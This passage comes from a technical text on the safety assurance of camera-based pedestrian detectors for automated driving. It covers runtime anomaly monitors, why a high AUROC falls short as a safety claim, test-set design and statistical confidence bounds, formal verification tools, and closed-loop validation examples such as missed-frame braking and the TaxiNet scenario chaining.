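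FACER reached an AUROC of 1.00 on test images with grey boxes, which had harmed the detector only a little. The results table gives no AUROC for boxes of white noise, which had pushed the detector's LAMR close to 100%. FACER may well detect these boxes too, since it handles noise over a whole image well, but the paper doesn't show that it does.

The other result shows that FACER can detect a change of dataset, with an AUROC of 0.90 for telling Cityscapes images from JAAD images. The paper doesn't report how well the detector finds pedestrians in Cityscapes, so some of these alarms could be for images that the detector handles well.

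### Anomalies as failed reconstructions

Gauerhof and Gu took a different approach in 2020 with the Reverse Variational Autoencoder (Reverse-VAE). Its generator network turns a short list of numbers into an image, and its encoder network learns to recover those numbers from the image. A third network learns to distinguish generated images from real ones, which pushes the generator to produce more realistic images.

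To check a new image, the encoder converts it into numbers and the generator rebuilds it from them. Because both networks have learnt only from normal images, they rebuild an unusual one badly. The anomaly score $A(x)$ is the share of the $n$ training images $x_i$ that have a smaller reconstruction error $E$ than the new image $x$:

$$A(x) = \frac{|\{x_i : E(x_i) < E(x)\}|}{n}$$

Gauerhof and Gu tested this method on handwritten digits, treating one digit as the anomaly and training on the other nine. The method usually returned an unfamiliar 7 as a 9 or a 4, and the difference between input and output revealed the anomaly. But for the digit 1 it did worse than guessing, because the single stroke of a 1 also occurs in many other digits. An unfamiliar object with a simple outline might escape detection on the road for the same reason.

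Reverse-VAE can also create data. Gauerhof and Gu subtracted the average numbers for a person's serious faces from those for the same person's smiling faces, and averaged the difference over many people. Adding the result to the numbers for a serious face made it smile. When they calculated differences without matching the faces by person, adding blond hair to a man's face produced a woman's face. Developers who used the method to add fog to street scenes would have to check that it didn't also change the pedestrians. The published tests use celebrity portraits, so they don't show whether the method works on street scenes.

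### Why a high AUROC isn't a safety claim

Take a monitor that catches 90% of abnormal frames and raises a false alarm on 10% of normal ones. If one frame in 1,000 is abnormal, then 100,000 frames include 100 abnormal ones. The monitor catches 90 of them and raises 9,990 false alarms:

$$P(\text{abnormal} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \cdot 0.001}{0.9 \cdot 0.001 + 0.1 \cdot 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

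Fewer than 1% of the alarms are real. At 30 images a second, the car gets about three false alarms every second.

If the scores of normal and abnormal images follow bell curves of equal width, this monitor has an AUROC of 0.965, which would look good in a research paper and matches FACER's on that hardest combination of unknown classes. Under the same assumption, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.90, like FACER on Cityscapes, catches about 70% of abnormal frames at a false-alarm rate of 10%. With a threshold strict enough for one false alarm in 1,000 normal frames, it catches only about 10%. AUROC doesn't show this because it averages over all thresholds and doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are.

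Waiting for three alarms in a row would reduce the false-alarm rate from 10% to 0.1% only if false alarms were independent, but like misses, they probably persist from one frame to the next.

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector flags input that differs in kind from the training data. The safety argument needs the detector's threshold and its error rates at that threshold. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) recommend requirements that state a false-positive rate at a given true-positive rate, instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector". They add that a low rate of missed anomalies matters more for safety than a high AUROC, although too many false alarms make people distrust the system.

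*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on landing aircraft by camera, uses three measures that fit this purpose. Safety gain is the share of dangerous images the monitor rejects, residual hazard is the share of dangerous images it accepts, and availability cost is the share of safe images it rejects. If every abnormal image is dangerous and every normal one is safe, the monitor above has a safety gain of 90%, a residual hazard of 10% and an availability cost of 10%. Developers still have to multiply these shares by the numbers of dangerous and safe images on a real journey.

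Verifying a strict limit on false alarms also takes a lot of data. Suppose the developers allow one false alarm per hour, or one in 108,000 frames. To support that limit with 95% confidence, they need about three hours of representative normal driving without a false alarm, but JAAD contains only roughly 46 minutes of video.

### Unfamiliar isn't the same as unsafe

Hodge and colleagues criticise researchers who treat "out of distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". In their example, a robot has learnt to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings, and a black ceiling is new to it but irrelevant to its task. Treating familiar inputs as safe is more dangerous, because a network may fail to learn a traffic sign that appears in its training data, and a monitor that looks only for unfamiliar images is unlikely to raise an alarm.

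Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, trained a monitor to predict failures of the detector YOLOv8. They labelled each training image as unsafe if YOLOv8 had missed at least one person in it. The monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and raises an alarm if the two don't match.

The monitor was tested on everyday photographs from the COCO dataset. Without a monitor, the detector found 64.3% of people. With the monitor, at a false-alarm rate of 5%, it found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted. Three monitors that detect unfamiliar features raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The test photographs resembled the training data, so these monitors had little to detect, even though the detector still missed many people.

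The 84.5% recall counts only people in the accepted images, so it doesn't mean that the detector found more people. The car would need another way to deal with the rejected images, and even in the accepted ones the detector missed about one person in six. The monitor's advantage also shrank on unfamiliar kinds of image. In rain, snow and fog, recall on accepted images was 71.4%, compared with 68.3% for the best of the three other monitors. Averaged over six unfamiliar kinds, which also included cartoons and tattoos, recall was 34.2%, compared with 32.8%. At 30 images a second, a false-alarm rate of 5% would produce up to 1.5 false alarms per second.

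### What the car does after an alarm

An alarm reduces risk only if the car reacts in time. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) describes three reactions, in which the car comes to a controlled stop, switches to a backup component, or continues at a lower speed and with more distance to the car ahead. The choice of reaction affects the alarm threshold, because a doubtful alarm can justify slowing down slightly but not an emergency stop.

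Yang and Wang's monitor checks that any object the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead has a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. In the CARLA simulator, the detector violated this rule in 31 of 100 difficult runs with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The monitor caught 29 of these violations. In one run, glare made the detector lose a person for 12 consecutive frames, and the monitor detected that a tracked person had disappeared. In the two runs it missed, the detector had classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence.

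The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs, so with 95% confidence the true rate is at most 3.6% of runs, or about one unnecessary reaction in 28 runs. The 29 out of 31 measures only how reliably the monitor enforces its own rule, because Yang and Wang counted a run as a failure if it broke that rule. It does not measure how many dangerous situations the monitor catches.

A rule about shares of frames also takes time to trigger. If the detector has found a person in 100 consecutive frames and the monitor counts all of them, the share drops below 90% only after 12 misses in a row. At 30 images a second, this takes 0.4 seconds, and a car at 60 km/h covers almost 7 metres in that time. The stopping distance of 50 metres leaves 1.5 seconds for all delays together, including the detector, the monitor, the decision and the brakes. Developers therefore need an upper limit on the monitor's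 computing time, but Hodge and colleagues found that few papers report running times and even fewer consider the worst case.

Some newer monitors are designed to warn earlier. *TRIM* (2026) summarises a lidar detector's internal activations much as FACER does, but over several frames, to look for signs of current or imminent misses. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) predicts collisions from the behaviour of the whole driving system. In simulated tests with Baidu's Apollo, it took 2.49 milliseconds per prediction and gave a median warning time of 2.8 to 4.2 seconds.

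Whether that is enough depends on how hard the car brakes. At a speed $v$, with deceleration $a$ and delay $\tau$, a car heading for a stationary obstacle needs a warning time of

$$t = \tau + \frac{v}{2a}$$

From 60 km/h, braking at 5.6 m/s² requires 1.5 seconds plus the delay, so a 2.8-second warning is enough if the delay is at most 1.3 seconds. Gentle braking at 2.0 m/s² requires 4.2 seconds plus the delay, which is longer than even the best median warning time. These are medians, so half of the warnings come later.

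### Independence from the detector's failures

A monitor is most useful when the detector fails, but the same cause can make both fail. Hodge and colleagues distinguish filters, which are part of the monitored model, from wrappers, which are separate algorithms around it. A wrapper's judgement can be more independent. FACER has its own small network, but all its information comes from the detector's features. If a firefighter produces almost the same features as an empty road, those features give FACER no sign that the detector has missed someone.

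Yang and Wang's rule applies to objects that the detector has classified as pedestrians, so it may never apply to a person the detector missed from the start. Zimmermann and colleagues add a second vision model, but it processes the same camera image, and glare can hide a person from both. A radar or lidar doesn't depend on the camera, but it doesn't help if the developers never considered firefighters and chose the training and test data for every component without them in mind.

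Developers can measure part of this dependence by testing the monitor on the detector's actual misses, not just on images with artificial noise. Suppose the detector misses 5% of pedestrians. If the monitor catches 90% of these misses, 0.5% of pedestrians remain without a detection or a warning. If it catches 90% of noisy images but only 30% of the actual misses, 3.5% do.

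## Verification: testing the trained network against its requirements

Verification checks whether the trained detector meets its stated requirements. Testers of conventional software take test inputs and expected results from the specification. A pedestrian detector has only a partial specification, so its testers need other sources as well. In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving* (2021), reprinted in Gauerhof's dissertation, Stephanie Abrecht, Gauerhof and four colleagues at Bosch divide the work into three questions: which images to test, how to know the right output for each, and how much testing is enough.

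### Which images to test

Software testers usually group inputs that the program should treat alike, then test a few from each group. This is difficult with images because no simple rule about pixel values separates children from adults or rain from sunshine.

Testers can work around the problem by altering images that already have labels, for example by darkening an image, covering part of it or mirroring it. Mirroring JAAD's images would turn right-hand traffic into the left-hand traffic of the UK, though any writing would be reversed. Developers also alter images for training, but they spread random changes thinly over a large dataset. For a test, they can take a few important images and increase one change in small steps to find where the detector starts to fail. The results apply only to scenes close to the original images.

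Testers can also derive test cases from the operating conditions. CV-HAZOP, a catalogue of hazards for computer vision, has 1,470 entries, and the street-scene dataset WildDash uses nine groups condensed from them. Combining conditions quickly produces too many cases to test. Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues cite a model of road layouts with 15 attributes and $1.8 \cdot 10^{12}$ combinations, which grow to $7.6 \cdot 10^{34}$ with a single pedestrian. Pairwise testing selects cases so that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together at least once. It needs only 420 cases for the roads and 189 for the pedestrian's appearance.

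If the model includes clothing and background, a pairwise test set contains a dark coat in front of a dark hedge. It may not contain the same coat and hedge in low sun, which combines three values. Each case is only a description, so somebody has to find or create an image that fits it. Pairwise testing has a good record with conventional software, but its value for computer vision was still unproven in 2021.

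Simulation can supply such images with exact labels, provided testers have first compared its results with real ones. It can produce failures that never occur on the road, which wastes effort, or miss failures that do occur there, which is dangerous.

### How to know the right answer

In testing, an oracle is a way to decide whether an output is correct. For a detector, the oracle can come from labels, the specification or relations between outputs.

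Labels usually serve as the test oracle. Suppose a JAAD image shows a man pushing a buggy over a crossing, with a hand-drawn box around him. The detector passes if one of its boxes overlaps the label with an IoU of at least 0.5. This works only for labelled images, and labelling is slow. Drawing detailed outlines for one Cityscapes image took more than an hour and a half on average.

Testers can use a specification to judge a detector's output without a hand-drawn bounding box. For RQ1.2, they could ask an adult to stand at a surveyed point on a crossing, 50 metres from the parked car. The detector fails if it places the person more than 50 cm from that point. But testers can check only what the specification contains, so a false detection beside the adult would not count as a failure.

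Testers can check relations between outputs without knowing where the pedestrians are. If they shift an image 20 pixels to the right, every box should also move 20 pixels to the right, apart from those at the edges. They can also run two separately developed detectors on hours of unlabelled video and inspect the images on which the two disagree. Such tests take little effort, but a detector that never reports anybody always passes the shift test, and comparing two detectors doesn't reveal pedestrians that both miss. These tests can therefore only supplement tests with labels or measured positions.

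### When to stop

Testers of conventional code often measure coverage, such as the share of program branches that the tests have run. Branch coverage means little for a neural network, because the network performs much the same calculations on every image. Researchers have proposed counting how many neurons the test images activate, but Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues found no convincing evidence that this helps. Images chosen to activate more neurons may reveal no more faults than ordinary altered images.

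In mutation testing, testers deliberately damage the network, for example by removing a layer, and check whether their test set reveals the damage. If it doesn't, the test set is too weak. However, it is unclear whether a missing layer resembles the faults that arise in real development.

Coverage of the ODD is easier to interpret, because if no test image shows fog, an engineer knows to add images that do. But this measure can't reveal a condition that nobody has listed.

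Because no single measure is sufficient, Abrecht, Gauerhof and colleagues recommend eight test sets, each with its own purpose and pass mark. The table shows how these sets apply to the pedestrian crossing.

| Test set | Purpose | Example at the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Standard set | Measure average performance | Clips held back from training |
| Variation within the ODD | Find conditions in which performance drops | One simulated crossing in sun, rain and fog |
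| Rare cases for the network | Find unusual inputs that it handles badly | Real images of camouflaged pedestrians |
| Rare cases for the system | Find out how detection errors affect the car | Simulated child running onto the crossing, with braking included |
| Vision hazards | Test known optical problems | Real images with glare or reflections |
| Altered inputs | Test robustness | Real images with noise or covered patches |
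| Controlled shift | Test a slightly different source of data | Clips from another camera |
| Consistency over time | Find flickering or jumping detections | Video of a complete approach |

Merging these test sets would hide failures, just as an overall score of 99.5% can hide 50 missed wheelchair users. If the detector misses everybody in glare, its miss rate on a separate glare set is 100%. The paper leaves the pass marks to the developers of each application.

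### What the pedestrian detector achieved

Gauerhof and colleagues ran a standard test on their detector. Its overall LAMR was 29.03% for pedestrians taller than 50 pixels, but results varied widely within this group. The table shows LAMR in per cent by the person's height in the image and how much of the person is hidden, with values for snow in brackets.

| Height in pixels | Fully visible | 25–75% hidden | More than 75% hidden |
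|---|---|---|---|
| 50–75 | 46.78 (39.30) | 54.12 (47.01) | 62.18 (55.89) |
| 75–100 | 20.22 (13.78) | 28.91 (19.08) | 36.49 (27.65) |
| 100–200 | 7.96 (9.08) | 16.14 (19.92) | 25.72 (32.21) |
| 200–400 | 7.47 (4.44) | 13.18 (7.92) | 19.05 (12.39) |
| 400–600 | 10.76 (no value) | 21.18 (15.77) | 31.03 (34.00) |

Occlusion makes people harder to detect at every size, but small size in the image can have a larger effect. The detector does better on people 100 to 200 pixels tall who are more than three-quarters hidden than on fully visible people 50 to 75 pixels tall.

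In snow, LAMR is lower in 10 of the 14 classes that have both values. This may be because dark clothes stand out against white ground. The snow in these clips is lying on the ground, so the figures don't measure how well the detector works in falling snow. The paper also doesn't give the number of pedestrians for each value, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

None of these results tests RQ1 at the required distance of 50 metres, where even an adult is only about 47 pixels tall. For fully visible people, LAMR more than doubles from the 100–200 pixel class to the 75–100 class, and more than doubles again in the 50–75 class. It is probably higher still below 50 pixels.

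RQ1 has no pass mark, and the paper doesn't state whether the detector meets it. RQ1.1 allows a rough comparison. If the detector missed a small pedestrian in 47% of frames, and each miss were independent of the others, it would miss the pedestrian in two or more frames in 77% of five-frame groups. The 47% is a LAMR, which averages miss rates over a range of thresholds, so the true figure at any one threshold could be better or worse.

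It could well be worse, because LAMR includes thresholds that produce many false positives. Even the strictest of its nine points allows one false positive per 100 images, or about one every three seconds at 30 images a second. Unless a later component removes these false positives, the developers would have to raise the threshold further, and the detector would miss more people.

### Requirements that remained untested

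Gauerhof and colleagues did not determine whether the detector meets its other requirements. They couldn't verify RQ1.1, the limit on missed frames, because they had no access to a processing pipeline that could produce the evidence. This should be the easiest gap to close, since JAAD's labels follow each person from frame to frame. Gauerhof and colleagues report no result for RQ1.2, the limit on position errors. JAAD's boxes mark positions in the image, so measuring these errors in centimetres would need other data.

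RQ2 requires the detector to work throughout the ODD, but JAAD's videos come from only five locations, and most come from one of them. Testing RQ2 fully would require recording and labelling scenes elsewhere, which takes considerable effort. RQ3 covers component failures such as a scratched lens. Testing it would require images from worn cameras or a validated way to simulate wear, and neither was available. The missing evidence for both requirements is specific enough for developers to plan how to collect it.

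### How many tests are in 82,000 images?

Suppose that an improved detector passes every test. Its true failure rate $p$ could still be above zero, because the testers may have been lucky. In $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing no failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence follows from

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

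The bound is about 1 failure in 27,000 images if JAAD's 82,000 images are treated as independent trials, but about 1 in 115 clips if its 346 clips are the trials instead.

The second figure is much closer to the truth. Neighbouring images are nearly identical, so most of the 237 images in an average clip add little evidence. Statisticians describe this with the correlation $\rho$ between the results for two images from the same clip. For $N$ images in clips of $m$ images each, the effective number of independent images is roughly

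$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With a correlation of 0.1, the 82,000 images are equivalent to about 3,300 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5 they are equivalent to about 690, and with a correlation of 1 to only 346, one per clip. Strictly, the formula applies to the precision of an average, so it is only a guide to the bound for zero failures.

Even 346 clips is too high a count for the crossing scenario. Developers can't count the clips they used for training, so if they hold back a fifth for testing, they have 69 clips and a bound of 4.3%. Gauerhof and colleagues found only 25 videos with designated or signalised crossings. Even if the network passed all 25, its failure rate could still be about 11%. (Their paper gives 82,000 images for each video, but a 15-second clip at 30 images a second has only 450. The dissertation gives 82,000 as the total.) The clips also share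 locations, so the bound applies at best to streets like those in JAAD.

To support a limit of 1 failure in 10,000 approaches, testers need 30,000 independent approaches without a failure. If one approach fails, the 3 in the formula rises to about 4.7, and they need about 47,000 approaches in total.

How developers split their data also matters. *Conformalized Safe Feasible Sets in Uncertain Decision Systems* (2026) calibrates a statistical guarantee for the widely used YOLO type of detector on everyday photographs. It assigns all objects from the same image to the same split, so no image is used for both calibration and testing. With video, keeping whole clips or locations together serves the same purpose. Such grouping doesn't make the objects within one image independent, though.

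### What formal verification can prove

A test covers one image at a time, whereas a formal proof can cover infinitely many. The property that researchers most often try to prove is local robustness. For a labelled image $x_0$, they want to show that

$$\text{the detector finds the pedestrian in } x \quad \text{for all } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

The condition means that no pixel value differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$. On a scale from 0 to 1, an $\varepsilon$ of 1/255 is a single step of brightness.

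A simple verification tool replaces each pixel value with the interval of values it may take, and carries these intervals through the network. If a neuron computes $2a-b$, with $a$ between 0.4 and 0.6 and $b$ between 0.1 and 0.3, the result lies between 0.5 and 1.1. If the lowest possible confidence at the output is still above the detection threshold, no permitted change to the pixels can make the detector miss the pedestrian.

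The intervals can be too wide, because this calculation ignores that neurons may depend on the same pixel. If two neurons both output $a$, their difference is always 0, but the calculation gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Better tools track linear relations between neurons and split difficult cases into smaller ones. Even these tools may fail to prove that a robust network is robust. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) mentions this problem for a network that locates key points on an airplane. It verifies the network under more realistic changes, such as brightness, contrast and patches that may cover part of the plane.

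Proving local robustness would provide useful evidence against the kind of brittleness that the noisy boxes revealed. But each proof applies only to small changes to one labelled image. A proof for an image of a man in a pale jacket doesn't cover another pedestrian, and it doesn't help if the network already misses the man in the original image.

### Why "contains a pedestrian" resists a definition

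A much stronger proof would cover every image with a pedestrian on the crossing. Engineers would have to describe all these images by constraints on the 3.7 million numbers that make up one image from the car's camera. If they instead allowed every combination of pixel values, the tool would find failures in images that no camera would ever take.

Some objects can be formally defined. *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (2026) presents a method for detecting a known target object. The method estimates the object's pose with a proven error limit and generates images of the object for poses within that limit. If one of these images matches the camera image exactly, the object is present. This requires a model that can generate the object's exact appearance. Nobody has a model that can do this for every pedestrian, because pedestrians differ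 in build, clothing and posture.

In *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2019) replaced the missing definition with a learned one. They studied an Audi network that computes the car's next waypoint and orientation from a camera image. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network's output never directs the car far to the left when the road bends to the right.

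People first label images according to whether the road bends right. A small classifier $h$ then learns to recognise this property from the values $v$ in one of the network's last layers. Let $g$ be the part of the network after that layer, $U$ the set of unsafe outputs and $S$ the set of values that the layer may take. The tool searches for a $v$ with

$$v \in S, \qquad h(v)=1, \qquad g(v) \in U$$

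If there is none, the property holds under two assumptions. The tool can handle a network that would otherwise be far too large because it examines only the last layers.

The first assumption concerns $S$, which Cheng and colleagues derived from the values the neurons took on the training images. If a neuron's values ranged from −0.1 to 0.6, the proof covers only that range, and a run-time monitor has to raise an alarm when the value leaves that range. The second assumption is that $h$ recognises right bends perfectly in every possible image, including those it has never processed. Cheng and colleagues call this perfect generalisation, and no test can establish it.

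For an $h$ that makes mistakes, they propose a statistical guarantee with probability $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the probability that an image has the property but $h$ doesn't recognise it. For a rare property, this guarantee can seem stronger than it is. Suppose 1% of images show a pedestrian on a crossing and $h$ misses a tenth of them. Then $\gamma$ is 0.1% and the guarantee is 99.9%, but the proof doesn't cover one in ten of the images that show a pedestrian on a crossing.

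Using data from a stretch of the A9 motorway in Germany, Cheng and colleagues proved under these assumptions that the network never suggests steering far left in a right bend. They couldn't prove that it never suggests driving straight on, and they suspect that the network itself is the reason. For traffic in adjacent lanes, $h$ did little better than chance. The network's last layers had probably discarded this information because it isn't needed to calculate a waypoint.

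The method is less promising for the central requirement on a pedestrian detector. A classifier $h$ for "contains a pedestrian" would have to do the same job as the detector, using the same features. As with FACER, both $h$ and the detector would miss a pedestrian who left no trace in those features, and the proof would still succeed. The proof would show only that the network reports the pedestrians its last layers represent.

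### How far the tools reach

VNN-COMP is an annual competition that compares tools for verifying neural networks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that the best tool solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either with a proof or with a counterexample. This share is high, but most of the problems are far simpler than a street scene.

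The competition's YOLO detector is a version of YOLOv2 with a much smaller network in place of its original core. It takes images of 52 by 52 pixels, while the camera at the crossing delivers about 450 times as many. At the camera's resolution, an adult 50 metres away would fill nearly the whole height of the smaller image. Verification must prove that, after small changes to the image, at least one box still predicts the same object with enough confidence. This property addresses missed pedestrians but allows any number of ghost detections. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes the same network and property, so this benchmark did not come closer to a real detector in 2026.

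The competition also includes networks that classify traffic signs in images of 30 to 64 pixels a side. One correctly classifies 96.5% of German signs, but only 88.2% of Belgian and 81.5% of Chinese signs of the same classes. An ordinary test on foreign signs reveals this weakness, but a proof of local robustness around German images would not.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this lowers their accuracy. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a tool can prove local robustness. On CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel images, one such network had an accuracy of 83.5% and a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of up to 2/255. The same type of network trained for changes of up to 8/255 had an accuracy of only 57.2% and a certified accuracy of 35.5%. A pedestrian detector that lost this much accuracy to gain proofs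 could easily be less safe. Verification is also slow. Across six networks of this kind, the best tool failed to finish 2,994 of 60,000 tasks within 1,000 seconds each.

The tools can be wrong. Eight of the 13 had at least one result that the organisers counted as incorrect or that lacked a valid counterexample, and one tool had 955, partly because of a late software bug. The runner-up, which the AI system Claude Code wrote over two months, had none. A safety argument that relies on a proof therefore also needs evidence that the tool is correct. The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that others can check. Rounding is another concern, because many tools assume exact arithmetic while the car's computer rounds numbers.

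Formal verification in 2026 can therefore support narrow robustness claims, preferably for small networks or the last layers of large ones. The claim that the detector finds pedestrians at 50 metres still depends on tests.

### Where a failed test leads

If the detector misses a girl on the crossing who is 45 pixels tall in the image, the testers should first check the test itself. The label may be wrong, or they may have altered the image so much that it no longer resembles anything in the ODD.

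If the test is sound, the developers turn to the training data. JAAD has few distant pedestrians, so it makes sense to record more of them and retrain the network. If the detector still misses people of this size, the cause may be the design, because the network may be too small or 45 pixels may hold too little information. A camera with a narrower view or a higher resolution would then help more than additional data.

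If no affordable design is good enough, the developers have to change the specification. They could make the cautious driving mode permanent and limit the car to 40 km/h. With the same braking and delay as before, the car would stop within 28 metres, and a child at that distance is about 54 pixels tall in the image instead of 30. This helps only if the vehicle keeps to the new limit. Shortening the required distance without lowering the speed would make the test easier to pass but leave the pedestrian in the same danger.

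Some failures show that a requirement is missing, as the statues did for ghosts. The developers then have to add it and derive data requirements and tests from it.

Retraining the network to repair a failure can change every weight, so a detector that now finds the girl may miss somebody it found before, and the testers have to run all the test sets again. Recordings that guided the repair no longer count as independent trials, so after a failure in 30,000 approaches, the developers may need thousands of new approaches to support the same limit.

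## Validation in the vehicle and confidence in the evidence

A detector that passes every test against RQ1 to RQ3 can still fail validation, which has to show that the whole car is safe in real use. A requirement may be wrong, for example if RQ1 is mistaken in assuming that people more than a metre from the crossing won't step onto it in time to matter. Tracking and planning may use the detector's output in a way nobody foresaw. The street may also differ from its description, perhaps because a new bus shelter hides people until they reach the kerb.

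According to *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026), ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas by whether developers know the scenario and whether the system is safe in it. Tests against written requirements mostly cover scenarios that developers know. Validation also has to provide evidence that few hazardous scenarios remain unknown.

### Fourteen missed frames

The stopped-car example of Salay and colleagues is detailed enough to show how a missed detection affects braking. The car approaches at 40 km/h and starts to brake gently 34.7 metres from the stopped car, to stop four metres behind it. In the worst case they found, braking stops when the gap is 19.65 metres, and the car accelerates because its planner now treats the road as clear. The other values in the table follow from Salay and colleagues' braking and acceleration rates.

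| Event | Gap | Speed | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector starts to miss the stopped car | 27.6 m | 35 km/h | The tracker remembers the car, so braking continues |
| Ninth miss in a row | 19.65 m | 29 km/h | The tracker drops the car and the planner accelerates |
| Fourteenth miss in a row | 15.3 m | 34 km/h | The detector finds the car again and emergency braking starts |

From 34 km/h, emergency braking takes 15.6 metres, 30 centimetres more than the distance available, so the car hits the other car at about 5 km/h. With only nine misses, it would have stopped in time. With 19 misses, the impact speed would be about 28 km/h.

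The position of the misses matters as much as their number. The same 14 misses are harmless if the tracker loses track of the stopped car when it is more than about 25 metres or less than about 10 metres away. Two separate runs of nine misses, 18 in total, are also harmless.

Safety also depends on the planner. If it held the speed constant for half a second after losing an object, the car would need 11 metres to stop and have 15.7, so it would avoid the collision without any change to the detector. Conversely, a new planner that accelerates harder could make a verified detector unsafe.

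The limit of 14 frames is therefore specific to one combination of tracker, planner and brakes. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) adopts the same nine and five frames for a camera-based detector, which is justified only if the rest of the car is the same. *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025) describes a far less tolerant controller. When perception lost the vehicle ahead for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, the controller treated it as a new object once it reappeared. Braking started 0.6 seconds late on average, and 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. There were fewer collisions in stop-and-go traffic, but the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank to less than a metre in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% without the errors.

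### Which errors deserve a closer look

Developers can't simulate every error in this detail, so they need a way to choose. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, rate a missed object by the hardest braking that it would have demanded while the detector was missing it. For an object at distance $R$ that moves at constant speed, with closing speed $\Delta v$ and delay $\tau$, the required deceleration is

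$$a = \frac{(\Delta v)^2}{2\,(R - \Delta v\,\tau)}$$

With the 0.3-second delay that Kaul and colleagues assume, a car travelling at 60 km/h must brake at 3.1 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian standing on the crossing if the detector finds the pedestrian at 50 metres. The required deceleration rises to 5.6 m/s² at 30 metres and 9.3 m/s² at 20 metres, the latter close to the physical limit.

A separate score for ghosts multiplies the average braking they would cause by how long they last. It partly fills the gap left by RQ1 to RQ3 and can change which system looks better. On the nuScenes driving dataset, AB3DMOT produced fewer ghost cars than CenterPoint (36,239 against 40,172), but its ghosts would have caused about 50% more unnecessary braking because they lasted longer.

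Across three systems and two datasets, 65% to 93% of errors fell below the paper's thresholds for critical errors. The rest are only candidates for closer study. The collision check ignores lanes, so about 90% of the missed cars that the braking score rated critical on nuScenes were outside the vehicle's path. The scores also come from recordings, in which the car can't react to the error. Kaul and colleagues therefore say that their metrics can't replace closed-loop validation, where each output of the detector influences what the car does and what its camera records next.

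Closed-loop tests usually run in a simulator, which itself needs validation. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) compares simulated results with two real drives, at 10 and 25 mph, in which a person partly blocked the view. In the slower drive, detection started with high confidence and then became inconsistent, and in the faster one it failed. Both failures resembled some seen in the simulator. This shows that such failures occur in reality, but two drives are too few to establish whether the simulator produces them at the right rate.

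### Chaining bright and dark scenarios

Formal analysis can also cover the closed loop if a simpler model replaces the network. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) uses a table of how often the network produces each output. Its main case is TaxiNet, a network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centreline of a taxiway. TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the line. The analysis has five steps.

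1. Divide the possible situations into a few states. Five zones for distance and three for heading give 15 states. A further state, "error", means that the aircraft is more than 8 metres off the line or more than 35 degrees off course. The model has no way out of this state.
2. Run the network on labelled images, separately for bright and dark light, and count its answers. The counts give the probability $\alpha_e(y \mid s)$ that the network answers $y$ in state $s$ under light condition $e$.
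3. Add the controller $g$, which turns an answer into a steering command, and the dynamics $f$, which turn a state and a command into the next state. The probability of moving from $s$ to $s'$ in one time step is then

$$P_e(s,s') = \sum_{y:\; f(s,\,g(y)) = s'} \alpha_e(y \mid s)$$

4. Repeat this for 20 time steps to get a scenario. Its summary consists of a vector $b$, the probability of an error from each starting state, and a matrix $A$, the probability of ending in each other state without an error.
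5. Chain the scenarios. For scenario 1 followed by scenario 2, the error probabilities are

$$b_{12} = b_1 + A_1 b_2$$

A small example by Watson and colleagues has two states. From state 1, a scenario leads to an error with probability 0.2, back to state 1 with 0.6 and to state 2 with 0.2. From state 2, the error probability is 0.1. Starting from state 1, two runs of the scenario give an error probability of $0.2 + 0.6 \cdot 0.2 + 0.2 \cdot 0.1 = 0.34$.

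The analysis uses only the network's outputs, so the network's size doesn't matter. This avoids the main obstacle to proofs about large networks. Computing all the TaxiNet summaries took 80 seconds on a laptop, and chaining them takes almost no time.

TaxiNet estimated the heading zone correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. When the aircraft was on the centreline and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet gave the right answer in 964 bright images and wrongly reported a turn to one particular side in 44. In dark images, it reported that same turn 621 times and gave the right answer only 499 times.

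The next table shows the highest possible error probability if the aircraft has at least a 90% probability of starting in the central zone and pointing straight ahead.

| Light in the two scenarios | Error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Bright and dark images pooled | 30.7% |

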